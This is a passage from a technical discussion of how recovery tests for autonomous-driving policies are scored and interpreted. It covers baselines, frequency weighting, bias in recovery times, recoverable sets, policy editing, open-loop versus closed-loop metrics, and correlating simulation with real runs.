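A percentage gain also depends on the baseline. The policy that learned to race first made 109 recoveries, which is 187% more than Stanley, a simple steering controller (38), and 153% more than the predictive controller (43), but only 16% more than the policy trained on recovery alone (94). The last comparison is the relevant one for judging whether learning to race first was worthwhile.

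Adding easy states would also shrink the percentage gain. If the grid had 100 more states from which both Stanley and the best policy recovered, their totals would be 138 and 209. The policy would still recover from 71 more states than Stanley, but the gain would be 51% instead of 187%, so raw counts are clearer.

To describe performance on the road, a recovery score should weight each state by how often cars get into it. Suppose policy A recovers from 90% of mild slides and 10% of severe ones, and policy B from 70% and 50%. On a test grid that is half mild and half severe, A scores 50% and B scores 60%. If 90% of real slides are mild, weighting by frequency gives A 82% and B 68%. An evenly spaced grid can therefore rank two policies in the wrong order for everyday use, even if every run is accurate.

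The same applies to ordinary lane keeping. In the failed turns that Gao and colleagues studied, the car was typically 0.23 to 0.52 m from the human's path when the model first planned wrongly. Kieto's smallest offset is 1 m, so every run in that protocol starts further out than this typical range. Large offsets help find a policy's limits, but the tester would need smaller ones to see how it handles its most frequent errors.

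### Why a worse controller can have a shorter recovery time

Researchers often report an average recovery time, but they can only average over successful runs, which favours controllers that fail the hard cases. Ilie and colleagues' best policy averaged 0.74 seconds over their whole grid, and the policy trained only on recovery averaged 0.45. The learned policy with the fewest recoveries, 87, had the fastest average, 0.39 seconds. On the states from which the Stanley controller recovered, the best policy and the recovery-only policy took almost exactly the same time.

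The bias is easiest to see in the tests on a real 1:10-scale car. From the medium starting state, Stanley recovered in 4 of 30 runs, taking 0.61 seconds on average, while the learned policy recovered in 28 of 29, taking 0.71 seconds. The same commands produced a slightly different slide each time, and Ilie and colleagues explain that Stanley's four successes must have been on the easiest slides.

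Comparing two controllers only on states from which both recovered removes this bias. However, this excludes every state from which the weaker controller failed, so the comparison may cover only easy slides. Another option is to assign each failure a fixed time. If a failure counts as 5 seconds, Stanley's average in the medium state becomes 4.4 seconds and the policy's becomes 0.9 seconds. These averages depend on the choice of 5 seconds, so it is better to report the share of all runs that recovered within half a second, one second, two seconds and so on.

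### Failures that no policy could prevent

Some starting states are impossible for any policy to recover from. The recoverable set can mean either the states from which a given policy can recover or the states from which at least one policy can, and a test should distinguish between the two.

For example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, with 0.85 m to spare on each side, on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. It is angled toward one of the lane lines, which it must not cross. If its sideways speed is u and it corrects with a sideways acceleration of a, it moves another u²/(2a) toward the line before its sideways speed reaches zero. The tyres limit a to 3.9 m/s². The table compares an immediate correction at that limit with a policy that waits 0.3 seconds and then corrects at 2 m/s².

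| Starting heading error | Sideways distance at the tyre limit | Sideways distance with this policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| 10° | 0.4 m | 1.3 m |
| 20° | 1.5 m | 4.0 m |

The policy stays in the lane when it starts at 5 degrees but fails at 10 and 20 degrees. A better policy could have stayed in the lane from 10 degrees, but no policy could have done so from 20 degrees, so that failure results from the car, the road and the success rule.

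In traffic, other road users also affect which states are recoverable, so a simple formula no longer works. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) estimates the sets of recoverable states with neural networks and uses them to correct an existing policy.

A policy's feasible set contains every state from which the car will never collide or leave the road if the policy keeps driving. In theory, the set can be found by marking every unsafe state, then marking every state from which the policy's next action leads to a marked one, and repeating the second step until no new states are marked. The remaining unmarked states are the feasible set.

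Their recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions would bring the car safely back into it. A function G measures how close a state is to the feasible set. G is 1 inside the feasible set and 0 in unsafe states. Everywhere else,

G(s) = β · max G(next state)

where the maximum is over all possible actions and β is slightly less than 1. Each step needed for the return multiplies G by β. With β = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a G of about 0.90, and a state with no safe way back has a G of 0.

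This definition depends on the policy that will take over afterwards. In one of Guan and Li's examples, a car on a motorway slip road could continue safely under a suitable policy, but it is outside the recoverable set because it can't get back to any state that the original policy can handle. The same issue arises when a recovery controller hands a car back to a driving policy after a slide.

The edited policy keeps the original network unchanged and uses a second network to add a correction to the original's planned path. A gate turns the correction on when the car leaves the feasible set and recovery still seems possible, and turns it off when the car returns to the set. Guan and Li tested the edited policy on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. For comparison, they retrained the whole original network by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios.

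| | Unsafe scenarios made safe, of 244 | Safe scenarios still safe, of 1,464 | Unsafe in total, of 1,708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | 1,464 | 244 |
| Edited policy | 117 | 1,451 | 140 |
| Fully retrained policy | 111 | 871 | 726 |

The two methods repaired about the same number of scenarios, but full retraining made 593 previously safe ones unsafe. This strongly supports correcting a policy only where it needs help. Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which is the share of the 244 scenarios that they repaired. The total fell by 43% if we include the 13 scenarios that became unsafe.

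Guan and Li prove that the edited policy stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves the car in the feasible or the recoverable set. They assume that both sets are known exactly and that the current state and action determine the next state. In practice, networks estimate the sets from simulated drives of limited length, and they make some errors. The gate opened in about 85 scenarios that the original policy would have completed safely, and 13 scenarios became unsafe, which couldn't happen with exact sets. The gate never opened in about 42 of the originally unsafe scenarios.

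Some of the 127 scenarios that remained unsafe may therefore have been recoverable. The network's assessment of the state may have been wrong, or the correction may have been poor. Guan and Li also did not displace the car, so these failures arose during ordinary simulated driving.

A controller's success proves that a state is recoverable, but a state where it fails may still be recoverable. On Ilie and colleagues' grid of 294 states, the best policy recovered from 109 and Stanley recovered from one where that policy failed, so at least 110 are recoverable. The best policy therefore recovered from between 37% and 99% of the recoverable states. To narrow this range, researchers would need to show that particular states are unrecoverable, for example with a calculation of tyre forces like the one above.

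### Open-loop error and closed-loop driving

Some tests check only the policy's plan from a displaced position and don't let the car follow it. A policy that scores better on such a test doesn't always drive better. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared open-loop errors with closed-loop results in several simulated towns and found an even weaker relationship than earlier studies had. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in CARLA, which fits the idea that a few difficult moments decide how a drive ends.

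*Continual Drive* compares open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same networks. Li and colleagues further trained PlanTF and Diffusion Planner on seven groups of nuPlan scenarios, one group after another, and checked whether each updated planner was better than the one it would replace. For PlanTF, open-loop error improved in 6 of 12 runs, but all four closed-loop scores fell in all 12.

Across the PlanTF runs, changes in open-loop and closed-loop scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, so a developer could still use open-loop error to find the less harmful updates, but not to determine whether any update was an improvement. In one run, the average error of the planned path fell by 1.5 m while the closed-loop score dropped from 0.528 to 0.454, although that drop is small enough to be due to chance. Another update increased the average path error by 1.6 m in the other groups of scenarios,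 yet the closed-loop score there rose by 0.23.

Averages also hid many changes in individual scenarios. Over the 12 PlanTF runs, later training turned 116 passes into failures and 117 failures into passes in scenario groups that the planner had already learned. Two policies with the same recovery rate may likewise recover from different states, so a developer who replaces one with the other should check which recoveries the new policy has lost.

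*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian et al., 2026) gives one reason why a plan close to the human's path can still lead to bad driving. Open-loop metrics measure how far each point of the plan is from the human's path, but not whether a car could move smoothly from one point to the next. In plans from VaVAM, a camera-based model, 44% of the points required turning, acceleration or a change in acceleration beyond set limits.

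Zhang and colleagues' method smooths each plan before the controller receives it. It keeps the car's recent positions and the last point of the plan fixed, and moves the points in between to minimise

3S + 8C + 0.05D

S is large when the spacing or direction of the points changes abruptly, C penalises sharp turns, and D penalises moving the points away from the original plan. The driving model doesn't change. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100 on 34 scenes in the HUGSIM simulator.

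| Model | Change in average distance from the human's path | Score before smoothing | Score after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 3 cm closer | 23.1 | 39.6 |
| UniAD | 3 cm further away | 27.8 | 37.3 |

A change of 3 cm would be almost undetectable in an open-loop test. VaVAM's plans were also closer to the human's path in drives that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 m) than in drives it completed (2.0 m).

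Part of the gain in the HUGSIM score comes from comfort, one of its components. On all 185 test scenes, VaVAM's overall score rose from 18.1 to 31.0. Its comfort score rose from 14 to 97, but the share of the route it completed rose only from 40.9% to 45.2%, and its score for avoiding collisions from 52 to 54. The collision score got worse for three of the other four models. But comfort can't explain all of the improvement, because VaVAM's score also rose from 11.0 to 24.5 in AlpaSim, which doesn't measure comfort.

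Zhang and colleagues found an even larger effect in AlpaSim. When they replaced the simulator's default controller with a simpler one, VaVAM's score without smoothing rose from 11.0 to 32.8. A policy that outputs a path could therefore fail a recovery test because its path is too rough for the controller, even if the path leads back to the lane. A tester could check for this by repeating the failed runs with smoothed paths and with another controller. Smoothing won't help if the path ends outside the lane, because it doesn't move the last point.

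### From a test score to driving on the road

The evidence is mixed on whether recovery tests predict everyday driving well. Goff and colleagues' lane-centring test started the car off-centre, and the policy that passed only 5 of 24 runs also did worst at lane changes. The exact 95% confidence intervals for its pass rate and for the best score, 24 of 24, are 7–42% and 86–100%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a policy that became much better at recovering from pushes did not get better at undisturbed turns.

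Comparing a few policies is not enough to establish whether recovery rates agree with ordinary closed-loop results. Two unrelated tests would rank three policies in the same order one time in six by chance, and five policies one time in 120. A convincing study would compare both measures for many policies. Cao and colleagues' comparison of 83 planners was large enough, but both of its scores came from simulation, and its displaced-view score gave little weight to large displacements.

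A good score on one kind of disturbance is weak evidence about other kinds. ChauffeurNet's test used the same kind of displacement as its training. Lee and Kong's policy succeeded in 82% of runs, but in 37% when the road was somewhat more slippery. Developers therefore have to test each kind of disturbance they claim a policy can handle.

Studies with real vehicles tend to lack road results for the policies that scored poorly. comma.ai collected road data from the two policies that had passed the lane-centring test, but Goff and colleagues report none for the policy that failed. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018) describes testing a physical vehicle from nine marked starting positions in two environments. The researchers used these runs, along with two turns at a junction, to choose the best model, and only that model drove the longer routes. In both projects,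 the policies with poor scores might have done just as well on the road, but there are no reported results to check this.

Ilie and colleagues also tested their weaker controller on the real car, and it did worse there too. But they had retrained the learned policy for that car, so it was driven by a different network from the one that recovered from 109 of the 294 simulated states. The experiment supports the training method more than the grid score's value as a predictor.

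A direct check would pair each real run with a simulated copy. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this for ordinary driving. It takes events from road tests of a learned policy, such as junctions, bends and stops, replays the first 2 seconds of each in simulation and lets the policy drive for the next 8. Measures such as the average distance from the lane's centre were highly correlated between the simulated and real drives. No car was deliberately displaced, so the result doesn't extend to recovery, but the same procedure would work with a car that starts off-centre on a closed track.

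Pairing real runs with simulated copies would also reduce the number of real runs a tester needs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real tests with many simulated ones. If a policy recovers in 14 of 20 real runs (70%) and in 16 of their 20 simulated copies (80%), the simulator overestimated recovery on these starts by 10 percentage points. If the policy then recovers in 85% of 1,000 further simulated runs, the corrected estimate for the real car is 75%. If real and simulated outcomes have a correlation of 0.8 and are weighted optimally, a tester would need only about 36% as many real runs to get the same precision as from real runs alone. The 20 real starts have to be a random sample from the same range as the simulated ones, or the correction may be wrong for the rest.
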